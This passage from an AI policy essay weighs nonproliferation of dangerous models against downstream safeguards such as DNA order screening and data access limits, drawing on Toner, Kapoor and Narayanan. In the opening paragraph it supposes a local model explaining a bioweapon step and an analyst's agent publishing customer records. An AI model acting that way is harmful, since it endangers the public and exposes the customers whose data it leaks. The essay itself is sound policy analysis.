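Some harms involve no bank, shop or other service that could intervene. For example, a local model can explain a step in making a biological weapon to a user who reads the answer on his own screen. If the analyst's agent publishes her company's customer records on an obscure website, the site's owner has no reason to object, and a rollback can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read them.

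The people who worry most about such cases want to control who gets the models. As Toner summarises their argument, AI will make catastrophic attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and society can't yet reliably stop them. They conclude that governments should keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards. Toner accepts their account of the danger but rejects indefinite nonproliferation as the answer.

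The argument for early control is strong when a single failure would be catastrophic. Stopping 99 of 100 attempts is very good for a bank dealing with forged invoices, but not good enough for a system meant to stop people from starting a pandemic.

However, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. DNA synthesis companies can screen customers' orders, whether or not an AI helped design the DNA. The employer can also limit leaks before data reaches a model, by deciding which records the analyst's account can open. These checks are imperfect, particularly when the attacker works in a well-equipped laboratory or the analyst needs the data for her job.

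Access controls also have limits, because they work only until an equally capable model leaks or is released. To keep a capability scarce after that, governments would have to watch a growing number of people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny.

Toner and advocates of nonproliferation disagree less than it first appears. Toner supports delaying the release of dangerous capabilities, and some of those advocates privately want little more than that. A delay is worth having for the rare model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but it would not have stopped the forged invoice from being paid, because an ordinary model on a home computer can do that.
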